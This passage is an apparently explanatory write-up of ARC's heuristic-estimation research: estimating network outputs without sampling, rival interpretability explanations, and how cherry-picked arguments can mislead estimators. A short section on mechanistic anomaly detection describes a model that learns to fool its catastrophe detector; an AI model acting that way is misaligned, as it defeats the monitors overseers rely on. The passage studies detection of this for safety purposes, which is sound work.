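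For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to a width of 1,024 and 16 layers to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The budget of 2^41 FLOPs again allows about 65,000 runs. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, so it isn't yet known whether the extra width is enough.

### Products of random functions

ARC has also worked on problems outside neural networks that raise the same difficulty in a simpler form. Each problem is to find the average of a product of many random functions.

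One problem is to estimate the probability that a random vector x in n-dimensional space makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with each of k random directions. Each condition restricts x to a *half-space*, which contains half of all vectors, so the presumption of independence gives 1/2^k. But when two directions are close together, a vector that meets one condition usually meets the other. For two directions 60 degrees apart, the correct probability is 1/3 rather than 1/4.

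We can write each condition as a function of x that returns 1 if x satisfies it and 0 if not. The probability is then the average of the product of these functions. Multiplying them all out would produce something far too complicated to store, so ARC alternates between two operations:

- *Deduction:* multiply the current approximation by the next function exactly.
- *Projection:* replace the result with the closest polynomial of low degree, as measured by squared error.

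After the last function, the algorithm reports the exact average of the polynomial. ARC calls such methods *deduction–projection estimators*. Cumulant propagation is another, because it works out the effect of each layer and then drops the cumulants that would take too much computation to keep.

The example with two directions shows what the projection keeps. Let v₁ and v₂ be vectors of length 1 in the two directions. We can draw x from a Gaussian, since only its direction matters. The closest polynomial of degree 1 to the first condition is

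1/2 + (v₁·x)/√(2π).

Multiplying this by the second condition and taking the average gives

1/4 + (v₁·v₂)/(2π).

At 60 degrees, v₁·v₂ is 1/2, so the estimate is about 0.330, close to the correct 0.333. If we had kept only the constant 1/2, the estimate would have been 1/4.

With more time, the algorithm can use a polynomial of higher degree. ARC uses the largest degree d for which n^d is no more than 1/ε², the number of samples that sampling would use in the same time. In 100 dimensions, with the time for 10,000 samples, the degree is 2 and the polynomial has about 5,000 coefficients. ARC reports that the method is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice when the directions are random. ARC doesn't have a solution for directions drawn from an arbitrary Gaussian distribution or produced by a learning algorithm.

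A similar method estimates how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula, a problem known as *random #3-SAT*. Each clause joins three variables with "or" and is true for 7/8 of all assignments. Treating two clauses as independent gives 49/64, or about 0.766, as the fraction of assignments that satisfy both. The correct figure is 0.781 if the clauses share a variable that appears the same way in both, and 0.75 if one clause contains the variable and the other its negation. A formula with many clauses contains a vast number of such overlaps, and the projection can keep only some of them. Because the remaining clauses are random, the algorithm can calculate in advance which information is likely to affect the final average most.

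ARC has also studied the *permanent* of a random n × n matrix. To calculate a permanent, we choose one entry from each row without using any column twice and multiply the chosen entries. We then add up the products for all n! ways of choosing. Dividing the permanent by n! gives the average product, which we can estimate by sampling some of the choices.

ARC includes matrices of random +1s and −1s among the cases it has solved, but this case is easy. The products for different choices are uncorrelated and average zero, so always answering zero has an expected squared error of 1/n!. For a 10 × 10 matrix, sampling would need about 3.6 million products to do as well. Matrices whose entries don't average zero are harder because their products are correlated. ARC's methods roughly match or beat sampling on half-spaces and #3-SAT, apart from logarithmic factors, but its method for these harder permanents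 is further behind.

### Training one layer

An explanation becomes necessary once training has shaped some of the weights. ARC has studied this in a two-layer network (one very wide hidden layer and an output unit) with Gaussian inputs. The first layer's weights are random, and training sets only the second layer's. The output also passes through an activation function, so the exact formula for networks with one hidden layer doesn't apply.

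ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because training might produce weights that make the high-order cumulants important. For example, the hidden layer might compute x₁² − 1 before the final activation function. This has an average of 0, and its next four cumulants are 2, 8, 48 and 384, so we can't safely assume that the high-order cumulants we drop are small.

The proposed method has two parts:

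1. Approximate the value before the final activation function by a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation contains the coefficients of this polynomial. If the number of samples to match is smaller than the number of hidden units, there is room to write them all down.
2. Calculate the cumulants of this value from the coefficients, and use them to estimate the average output. Each cumulant is an infinite sum, and every term combines several copies of the coefficients.

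ARC believes that a program could learn the coefficients during training without taking much longer than the training itself. Computing the sum is still unsolved in general. If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, there is enough time to add up the terms by brute force. Otherwise, the estimator needs a faster way to calculate the terms and a way to identify which ones it can ignore.

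In 2025, ARC described the work as substantial progress but not a solution, and didn't know whether the finished algorithm would be faster or slower than sampling in practice. Wu and colleagues still listed trained MLPs as an open challenge in May 2026. There is therefore no measured error for the one case in this line of work where the explanation contains something learned.

### Small networks with fully trained weights

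Two studies from 2024 did measure results on trained networks. Neither used cumulant propagation.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of a network to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to return the largest of k numbers. The accuracy is an expected output over all possible lists, with right answers scored 1 and wrong answers 0.

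Running the network on every list proves the exact accuracy. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, that takes about 16.8 million runs. A shorter proof has to treat many lists at once. The transformers in this study solve the task by giving more weight to larger numbers and copying the one with the most weight. A proof can use this pattern to group lists. For instance, it can consider only the largest number, the largest of the others and the number in last position, and assume the worst about everything else. This leaves 64³, or about 262,000, combinations. It gives a lower bound on the accuracy that is certain to be correct but may be well below the true figure.

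Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing proofs. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of how the network worked gave tighter bounds. Knowing the network's exact accuracy let them grade explanations without asking anyone which was more convincing, which is what ARC wants a correct value to make possible.

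The main obstacle was noise, the many small and apparently patternless ways in which a trained network deviates from the mechanism a person would describe. A proof must allow for all of these deviations pushing in the wrong direction, so the losses compound from one step to the next. An estimator based on heuristic arguments can treat unrelated deviations as mostly canceling, but it gives up the proof's guarantee, so its estimate can be too high or too low.

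### Rare outputs in language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the only study here that used language models. They estimated how often small transformers with one, two and four layers produce particular rare tokens on the eight input distributions described earlier. Each method could use 2^16 (about 65,000) runs, compared with 2^32 for the reference values. A token with a probability of one in a million would appear in that many runs only about 6% of the time, so naive sampling usually gives an estimate of zero.

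One approach was *importance sampling*, which favours inputs that are likely to produce the token. It draws each input x with probability q(x) instead of its real probability p(x), then multiplies the result by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the difference. Suppose a model produces the token only when its prompt ends with a certain word, which has a probability of one in a million. We could make half of our prompts end with that word and count each of those as 2 × 10^−6. With 65,000 runs, the typical error would be about 0.4% of the correct value. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which inputs to favour. Wu and Hilton searched for them in two ways, one that used the model's gradients to choose each prompt token separately and one that made a series of random changes to whole prompts.

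The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, runs the model on ordinary inputs and fits a probability distribution to its internal values near the output. It then uses this distribution to estimate how often the rare token would score highest, even if this never happened in the sample. In one version, Wu and Hilton fitted a Gaussian to the gap between that token's score and the highest score. In another, they split the model's last set of internal values into two parts and presumed that the parts were independent. They could then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any run, so n runs gave n² combinations.

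Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than activation extrapolation, and both did better than naive sampling. This was disappointing for anyone who hoped to avoid searching for inputs, because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that produce the behaviour. If such inputs exist but are too hard to find, it can return an estimate near zero.

Activation extrapolation has since led to a better method, at least for random networks. Wu and colleagues note that their 2026 method for rare events, which uses cumulant propagation, shares features with it. Both methods describe the distribution of a network's internal values and estimate a small probability from its tail. Cumulant propagation derives the distribution from the weights, whereas activation extrapolation fits it to samples.

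AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks published by ARC, is an intermediate case between random MLPs and language models. Each network has fewer than 1,500 parameters. One ARC researcher guesses that estimating the average output might be no harder for many of these networks than for a random MLP, but this guess doesn't extend to finding an algorithm that works on any trained network.

So far, estimates that use no samples have beaten sampling only for networks with random weights or for random mathematical objects. The trained networks in these studies are either small enough for someone to check every input or, in Wu and Hilton's case, have at most four layers. The best method in Wu and Hilton's study runs the model on chosen inputs.

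## Can a wrong explanation give the right number?

ARC pointed out that the first version of the matching sampling principle lets an explanation pass just by stating the average output. For the three-bit circuit, the whole explanation could be "0.25". An estimator that repeats this number has no error and takes almost no time, but the explanation contains nothing about how the circuit works.

A false explanation can also give the correct value. Suppose someone claims that the circuit outputs 1 when two independent fair bits are both 1. The presumption of independence then gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is correct. But the circuit actually outputs 1 when z3 is 1 and exactly one of z1 and z2 is 1. Gate-by-gate reasoning starts from the circuit's real gates, yet it gives 30/64. If we judged explanations by this number alone, we would prefer the false explanation to the gate-by-gate one.

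### Asking about many contexts

To fix this, ARC asks many questions about the same network. We split the input into a *context*, c, and the rest, x. For each context, we hold c fixed and average the output over x to get a separate correct value, E_x[M(c, x)]. The explanation must be complete before we draw a context at random, so writing down one average is no longer enough. ARC reasons that an estimator that captures the network's structure should do at least as well as sampling on a wide range of questions about the network, as long as nobody picks the questions to make it fail.

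In the full version of the principle, the estimator must still meet the earlier requirements on time and method for every tolerance ε, but the limit on its error becomes

E_c[(G(c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))],

where G(c) is its estimate for context c. The left side is the squared error, averaged over random contexts. The right side is the average squared error we would expect from sampling 1/ε² values of x in each context.

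ARC's experiments on random MLPs are a special case in which the weights are the context. The explanation must be written before anyone sees the weights, so it can't contain the average output they produce. In ARC's two-layer problem, the random first-layer weights are the context, and the explanation may depend only on the trained weights in the second layer.

The estimator has to be accurate only on average over contexts. ARC thinks requiring accuracy in every context would be too much, because a context might encode a program for the network to run, and no explanation written in advance can describe every program. But a false explanation can then pass if it fails only in rare contexts. Suppose it gives the correct value except in one context in a million, where it gives 0 and the correct value is 1. Its average squared error is 10^−6, which is as good as averaging 250,000 samples if the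 variance of the output averages 1/4. The explanation fails the principle at small enough ε, but it would pass an experiment that compared it with 100,000 samples. A developer worried about catastrophes would particularly want to know about such contexts.

### The three-bit circuit with a context

Let z3 be the context. When z3 is 0, the circuit always outputs 0. When z3 is 1, it outputs 1 if exactly one of z1 and z2 is 1, which happens half the time. The correct values are therefore 0 and 1/2.

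We can now score the three accounts, assuming that the estimator relies on the account alone and doesn't run the circuit.

- **Two fair bits.** The invented account doesn't mention z3, so it gives 1/4 in both contexts. It is wrong by 1/4 each time, and its average squared error is 1/16.
- **Gate by gate.** When z3 is 1, both OR gates output 1, so A and B each have probability 1/2 and the estimate is 1/2, which is correct. When z3 is 0, A and B each get an estimate of 1/4, and the final estimate is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 instead of 0. The average squared error is half of 9/64, or 9/128.
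- **The true formula.** The circuit computes z3 AND (z1 XOR z2). This gives 0 and 1/2, with no error.

The variance of the output is 0 when z3 is 0 and 1/4 when z3 is 1, so it averages 1/8. Sampling N inputs in each context therefore has an expected squared error of 1/(8N). The invented account has an error of 8/128, the same as two samples, so it fails the principle for any larger N. Its error is still slightly smaller than the 9/128 of gate-by-gate reasoning. The repair shows that the invented account is inadequate, but doesn't rank it below the more honest gate-by-gate reasoning.

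An explanation that contains only the overall average has a squared error equal to the variance of the correct values across contexts. Here that variance is 1/16, and adding the average variance within a context, 1/8, gives the output's total variance of 3/16. The less the context affects the average output, the smaller the explanation's error. If we choose z1 as the context instead, the correct value is 1/4 whether z1 is 0 or 1, so the invented account has no error.

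A false account can also pass the test with z3, such as the claim that the circuit computes "z3 AND a fair coin". This gives 0 when z3 is 0 and 1/2 when z3 is 1, so its error is zero. The circuit contains no coin, but z1 XOR z2 behaves exactly like one as long as we average over at least one of the two bits. The difference appears only when we fix both z1 and z2. The correct value is then 1/2 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same, while the coin account always gives 1/4.

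| Average squared error | z1 fixed | z3 fixed | z1 and z2 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fair bits are both 1 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Gate by gate | 1/32 | 9/128 | 0 |
| z3 AND a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| z3 AND (z1 XOR z2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gate-by-gate reasoning is perfect in the last column because nothing random can make A and B vary together once we fix z1 and z2. Which of the two imperfect accounts does better therefore depends on the context someone chooses.

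Using more contexts can help. In the terms of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of interpretability research, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer every question exactly. The paper also warns that a preference for simple explanations won't always settle which of the remaining ones to accept. In the circuit, for example, "z1 AND z3" and "z2 AND z3" both have zero error when z3 is the context, and both are false. Simplicity can't decide between them, because they are equally simple and the circuit is symmetric in z1 and z2 (exchanging them only exchanges A and B).

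### Memorised answers

With z3 as the context, an explanation can still contain the answers ("0 if z3 is 0, and 1/2 if z3 is 1"). This is one reason ARC's limit on the explanation's length matters. A network with a million weights is allowed an explanation about as long as its list of weights. A table of all 1,024 answers fits easily if the context has 10 bits. But with 100 bits, the full table needs about 10^30 entries, and a table of a million entries would cover so few contexts that it would hardly change the average error.

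Long contexts don't help if the correct value is the same in all of them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a circuit with eight input bits that always outputs 1. Its top half is an arbitrary arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its bottom half computes the opposite of the top half, and a final OR gate joins the two. If we notice only the final OR gate, we estimate the average output as 3/4. If we also notice how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond, the estimate rises to about 0.78. If we then notice that the AND and OR gates correspond too, it rises to 1. The statement "the output is always 1" gives the correct value in every context without describing either half, while the two partial but accurate explanations give the wrong value.

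ARC used this circuit to illustrate an earlier standard, which measured how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. Under that standard, a lookup table could be a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts, if no other explanation left less to coincidence.

Sometimes ARC allows an explanation to include something close to the answer. Under the principle, a good explanation only has to exist, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version that requires an algorithm to find it. The explaining algorithm gets the same random seed as the training algorithm, can take at most a constant factor longer, and writes the explanation during training. The limit on error then applies on average over random seeds as well as contexts.

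Suppose training consists of trying many random settings of the weights and keeping the one with the highest average output. The average is high through luck, and no structure in the weights accounts for it. The explaining algorithm can detect this by following the training, but its explanation can only assert that the average is unusually high, which the estimator can't check quickly. ARC accepts such assertions if they reflect how training selected the weights, but not if they describe randomness that arose by accident. Requiring explanations that the estimator can check would mean multiplying its time by the length of the list of weights, and ARC doesn't expect this to be feasible in practice.

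This policy seems reasonable, but the error score can't be used to enforce it, because a statement that the average is unusually high improves the estimate by the same amount whether someone derived it by following the training or worked out the answer and wrote it down.

### Circuits that compute the same function

The formula z3 AND (z1 XOR z2) has no error in any context, but it doesn't describe the circuit's gates. The circuit computes A and B and then checks whether they differ, and none of its gates computes z1 XOR z2.

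An expected output depends only on the output for each input and how likely each input is. If two circuits give the same output on every input, their expected outputs agree in every context and under every input distribution. An explanation that is correct for one will therefore get a perfect score when tested on the other, even if it is wrong about how that other circuit works.

To tell the circuits apart, we have to look at their gates or intervene on them. If we force A to be 0, the output is B, which averages 3/8. A circuit that computes z1 XOR z2 and then combines the result with z3 has no gate A to force. We could test this with expected outputs by adding a context bit that switches A off. The formula would then give 1/4 instead of the correct 3/8. But this changes the computation we are testing, and we would have to decide in advance which interventions matter.

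### Many explanations for one trained network

Several explanations of a trained network can pass even when researchers test them by intervening on the network's internals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation of what a network does. They used networks small enough for a computer to go through an enormous number of candidate explanations.

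Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three units each, which they trained to compute the XOR of two bits. They searched for explanations in two ways.

One search through every possible subnetwork found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly when everything else was deleted. Each was then checked for ways to interpret its units as logic gates, so that each unit's values matched what its gate should output. The subnetworks had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

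The other search began with the algorithm. XOR can be written as several combinations of AND, OR and NOT. Méloux and colleagues took two of these and looked for them inside the network. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, copied the values of certain units, and pasted them into a run on another input. They then made the corresponding swap in the algorithm. A match was perfect if the network and the algorithm always gave the same output after the swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

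The problem got worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one matching algorithm and location, and none had exactly one interpreted subnetwork. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, a search found 3,209 working subnetworks in the last few layers alone.

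These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one subnetwork, but these use only six ways of translating the units' values into 0s and 1s. Interpretations that share a translation can differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of inputs that never occur. For example, one has an OR gate where another passes on the gate's first input. That still leaves six different translations, and Méloux and colleagues also left out explanations that spread a single logic gate over several units.

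*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any network can be matched with any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. A complicated enough translation can supply whatever the network lacks, much as a long enough table can supply the answers in ARC's test.

### Do language models have the same problem?

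Language models have too many candidate explanations to check them all, but researchers have found rival explanations by looking for them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 has to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. They first found a small subnetwork that could do the task by itself, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two subnetworks have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, and both choose the right name every time.

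It is less clear that the intact model uses both subnetworks. When Chen and colleagues removed either one and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though more than 90% of the other subnetwork remained. Either the 96 connections the two subnetworks share are very important, or the rest of the model interferes with a subnetwork that works well on its own.

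Two subnetworks may also differ without being different explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 subnetworks from five language models for the task of continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt, using common words for some and rare words for others. The subnetworks had different connections, but those found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the subnetworks achieved at least 99% of their performance. The researchers concluded that the search had chosen arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. As a check, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the same tests found two mechanisms in those models.

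This answers only part of the worry that Méloux and colleagues raised. Some rival explanations may be partial descriptions of one mechanism, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a later study of how explanations change with the analyst's choices, found that its subnetworks were not interchangeable.

A small experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) resembles the coin account of the three-bit circuit more closely. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero made almost no difference. The chosen neurons had nearly the same values for every question, and the model needed those values whatever the city was. When Yavuz replaced them with values from questions about other capitals, the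 answers hardly changed. The natural explanation, that the neurons contain information about the city in question, therefore passes the test with zeros but fails the test with swapped values.

### Is the right number enough?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that rival explanations do no harm if they all make correct predictions. They compare this position with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate with either Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two formulations describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, and favours judging decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention.

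The reply works when someone wants only the average output and will use the explanation in the same contexts and with the same input distribution as in the test. ARC's plan to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is one such case. If z3 is the only context we will ask about, "z3 AND a fair coin" is as useful as the true explanation. We would have no reason to reject an accurate risk estimate just because another explanation leads to the same estimate.

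A wrong explanation that gives the right average can fail when the inputs change. If z1 and z2 are always equal, for example, the circuit never outputs 1, but the coin account and the claim about two fair bits both still give an average of 1/4. The formula z3 AND (z1 XOR z2) correctly gives 0. To predict the average after such a change, an explanation has to be right about the function the circuit computes, though it can still be wrong about the gates.

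Someone who wants to modify the circuit also needs to know about the gates, because the formula doesn't show what will happen if gate A breaks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes two theories as equivalent in practice only if they agree about interventions as well as predictions. It also warns that an appeal to usefulness can become an excuse for vagueness when researchers claim success on easy measures and avoid harder questions about whether their results generalise.

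One of ARC's intended uses for explanations requires more than the right number. ARC hopes to use *mechanistic anomaly detection* to catch a model that has learned to fool its catastrophe detector. It would explain why the detector normally gives 0 during training, then flag any input for which the detector gives 0 for an unusual reason. Training would push the model to avoid the flagged cases as well as the detected catastrophes.

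Suppose A and B are two alarms and the circuit's output of 0 means "no problem". Six of the eight inputs give 0. Neither alarm goes off for four of them, but both go off for the other two, in which z1 and z2 are both 1, and the XOR gate cancels them out. If neither alarm went off during training, a 0 that comes from two alarms is the kind of case ARC wants to flag. The formula z3 AND (z1 XOR z2) gives the correct average in every context, but it doesn't include A or B, so it can't be used to distinguish a 0 with no alarms from a 0 with two.

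## Can a sound argument make an estimate worse?

Yes, even a proof can make an estimate worse. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues gave the example of estimating A + B + C, where each number is either +1 or −1 and we have no reason to expect either value over the other. The default guess for each number is 0, so the guess for the sum is also 0. A proof that A is 1 then raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the correct sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

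There is nothing wrong with the proof or with the revision. With A equal to 1, there are four possible cases:

| B | C | Correct value | Squared error before the proof | Squared error after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | | | 3 | 2 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the proof makes the estimate worse a quarter of the time, but it reduces the average squared error from 3 to 2.

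Suppose that someone wrongly claims that A is −1. The estimate becomes −1, which is exactly right in the last case. If we knew only that one correct value, we would prefer the false claim to the proof. But over all four cases, the false claim gives an average squared error of 6, twice the error with no argument.

The more terms a sum has, the less we can learn from one case. With a hundred numbers instead of three, a proof of one number's value makes the estimate worse exactly half the time, and the average squared error falls only from 100 to 99. We would need about 1,600 such sums for the average improvement to be twice its standard error, compared with about 32 sums of three numbers.

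The same thing happens in the sum of twenty digits that Christiano and colleagues used as their running example in 2024. The first estimate is 90 and the correct value is 78, but the first proof moves the estimate to 90.5. Taken in order, nine of the twenty proofs move the estimate further from 78. After sixteen proofs the estimate is back at 90, and the last four bring it down to 78.

### An equation with no solutions

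Estimates in number theory can move back and forth in the same way. Fermat proved that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, so the correct probability of a solution is 0. Christiano and colleagues worked out the probability we would estimate without the proof.

Let a be at least as large as b. Then a⁴ + b⁴ is greater than a⁴ and no greater than 2a⁴. This range contains a⁴ whole numbers, of which a have the form a⁴ + b⁴ and about 0.19a are fourth powers. If we presume that the two properties are independent, the expected number of matches is about

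a × 0.19a / a⁴ = 0.19/a².

When a is 6, there is only one fourth power in the range, and the estimate is 1/6³, or about 0.5%. Combining the estimates for every value of a gives a 2.8% chance that the equation has a solution. Four further arguments then change this figure:

| Argument | Revised estimate |
|---|---|
| Presumption of independence only | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
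| If a and b share a factor, dividing by it gives a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Sums of the form a⁴ + b⁴ and fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers always leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

We can confirm the first of these arguments by hand. Only one fourth power, 7⁴ = 2,401, lies between 6⁴ = 1,296 and twice 6⁴. Subtracting 1,296 from 2,401 leaves 1,105, which isn't a fourth power because it lies between 5⁴ and 6⁴.

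All four arguments rely on true facts, but the last two move the estimate away from 0. Remainders on division by other numbers change the estimate further, sometimes up and sometimes down. We can't conclude from this one equation that the upward adjustments are mistakes. To find out whether they help, we would have to apply them to many similar equations and count how many have solutions.

Checking more values of a increases confidence much faster. Large solutions are so unlikely that the estimated chance that no solution exists reaches 99.99% after a modest number of checks.

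These percentages measure only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that everyone has overlooked an important relation, as happened with cubes. The same method gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution, and it has none. For cubes, the expected number of solutions for each a shrinks only in proportion to 1/a, and these numbers add up to infinity. Allowing for shared factors multiplies the total by about 0.61, which leaves it infinite, so the probability stays at 1.

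The estimate falls to 0 only when we account for the identity described earlier, which would turn a solution with numbers around 10 into one with numbers in the billions.

But a long search can also fail by chance. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, spaced very far apart. It took until 1988 for someone to disprove the conjecture, and the smallest solution is

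95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

### Cherry-picked arguments

The errors can be much larger than in these examples if someone chooses the arguments to mislead. In the sum of twenty digits, nine digits are 5 or more. An estimator given only the proofs for those nine digits estimates the sum as 109.5, and one given only the other eleven proofs estimates it as 58.5. The correct sum is 78, so both estimates are worse than the original guess of 90, although every proof is valid.

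This problem gets worse in longer sums. If we add up a million numbers that are each +1 or −1 at random, the total is typically within a thousand or so of zero. But someone who reveals only the +1s can raise the estimate to about 500,000.

Christiano and colleagues considered whether more arguments would eventually correct the estimate. They showed that this can fail for infinite sums such as

±1 ± 1/2^(2/3) ± 1/3^(2/3) ± …

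With random signs, the sum almost certainly converges to a finite value, usually within about 2 of zero. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and those among the first million total about 149. However many terms an estimator has used, someone can raise its estimate as far as they like by revealing more positive terms, and someone else can then lower it by revealing negative ones.

A debate between two people who want opposite answers doesn't solve this either. Suppose we replace each sign with 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. These values still average zero, and the sum is still finite. The debaters take turns revealing terms. The one arguing for a high value can always reveal a 2, while the opponent can only reveal a −1. The 2s are rarer, so they tend to come later in the sum, where the terms are smaller, but this doesn't fully offset their larger size. The estimate therefore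 grows without limit.

A proof that the correct value lies within certain bounds doesn't help either. If we cap the running total at −1 and 1, selected arguments can still move the estimate back and forth between nearly −1 and nearly 1 forever.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that we have to consider how someone selected the arguments as well as what they show. In the A + B + C example, suppose that someone proves the value of every number that is +1 and says nothing about the rest. An estimator that ignores this selection has an average squared error of 3 over the eight possible cases, the same as with no proofs. But if we know how the person chose the proofs, we can infer that every number without a proof is −1 and calculate the sum exactly.

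A heuristic estimator can't do this because its only inputs are the quantity and the arguments. Christiano and colleagues therefore regard its answer as a reasonable belief only when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. They hoped that this problem affects only "poorly behaved" quantities such as these infinite sums, but they couldn't say exactly which quantities those are. They also promised to suggest a weaker guarantee that estimates converge, but the discussion ends without one. They wrote that if cherry-picking caused the same problem for quantities in general, no estimator could pass their 2022 test, which requires an estimator to withstand misleading arguments.

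### An error that revealed a missing relation

A bad estimate can also lead to a better argument. Christiano and colleagues give an example about *Hamiltonian cycles*. In a set of points joined by weighted one-way links, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route that follows the links, visits every point once and returns to its start. Its weight is the product of the weights of its links, and the task is to estimate the total weight of all such cycles. Even a rough approximation is extremely difficult in general, but we can list every cycle when there are only a few points.

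Suppose there are three points. The link from point 1 to point 2 has a weight of 100, and the other five links each have a weight of 1. There are two cycles. One uses the heavy link and has a weight of 100, and the other has a weight of 1, so the correct total is 101. We can estimate it in several ways:

- **From all the links.** The average weight is 105/6 = 17.5. Two cycles of three links each give 2 × 17.5³, or about 10,719.
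- **From the links leaving each point.** Every cycle leaves each point once. The average weights of the links leaving the three points are 50.5, 1 and 1, which gives 2 × 50.5 × 1 × 1 = 101.
- **From the links arriving at each point.** The same reasoning again gives 101.
- **From both arguments together.** Christiano and colleagues use one more presumption of independence to combine the estimates from leaving and arriving links. In effect, they multiply the two and divide by the estimate from all the links. This gives 101 × 101 / 10,719, or about 0.95.

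Combining two exact estimates has produced one that is more than a hundred times too small. Christiano and colleagues found that the combined estimate was better than either estimate alone for many kinds of random graph (a set of points joined by links). But when a few links had far larger weights than the rest (heavy-tailed weights), it was sometimes much worse than even the crude estimate from all the links.

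They traced the failure to a relation they had overlooked. The combined estimate is based on picking three links at random, where heavier links are more likely to be picked and the same link can be picked more than once. It assumes that having one link leave each point is independent of having one link arrive at each point. But if the same link is picked twice, both conditions fail. In our example the heavy link has 100/105 of the total weight, so it is nearly always picked at least twice.

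The solution is to presume independence only among selections without repeats. In the example, 0.5% of selections have three different links, compared with 56% if all the links had the same weight. Multiplying the estimate by the ratio of these figures, about 106, raises it from 0.95 to exactly 101. For larger graphs, Christiano and colleagues estimated the probability of no repeats by presuming independence again. The result was usually much better than the estimates from leaving or arriving links alone.

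The error showed that something was missing, but people still had to work out what it was. Christiano and colleagues believe a failure like this always means someone has overlooked an argument. They cite Pafnuty Chebyshev's 1853 observation that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1. They think many decades passed before anyone recognised a heuristic argument for this. They judge that mathematicians have adequately explained most well-studied patterns of this kind, but they base this on an informal impression of the field.

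### Errors that can't be predicted

Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Under this principle, an estimate can get worse through bad luck but not through a systematic mistake. When we estimate A + B + C, for example, we know that learning the value of A will change the estimate to 1 or −1, but we can't predict which.

In symbols, their first formal version, the iterated estimation condition described earlier, is

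G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Here G is the estimator, Y is the quantity, Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a smaller subset of Π. The condition is based on the *law of iterated expectations*, under which our current expectation of a quantity equals our current expectation of what we will later expect it to be.

A second condition, *error orthogonality*, is that the estimator's other estimates shouldn't help it predict its error either. For example, once the estimator has a proof of the first digit, the remaining error in its estimate of the sum of the twenty digits should be unrelated to that digit. If it predicted that it would underestimate the sum whenever the first digit was high, it would not be making full use of the proof.

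Both conditions require the estimator to estimate its own output, and a special rule for these self-estimates might be enough to satisfy them. The conditions are also little help in designing an estimator, because even their simplest consequences concern expressions that contain the estimator's entire program.

Christiano and colleagues therefore turned to the accuracy condition mentioned earlier, which uses the actual errors over a distribution of problems. In its general form, an estimate f of Y is *X-accurate* if

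E[(Y − f) × X] = 0,

where X is something that we can calculate easily for each problem. If X is always 1, the condition says that the errors average zero. If X is f itself, they call the estimate *self-accurate*.

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The estimate 6c₂ has an average error of zero, but it isn't self-accurate, and halving it reduces the average squared error from 13 to 4. The new estimate, 3c₂, is self-accurate but not c₁-accurate, because its error is 2c₁. Adding 2c₁ makes it exact. Christiano and colleagues proved that, in general, an estimate is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X can't reduce its average squared error.

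A heuristic estimator is self-accurate if its error is also uncorrelated with every estimate it would have made from fewer of the arguments. It follows that, whenever we add an argument,

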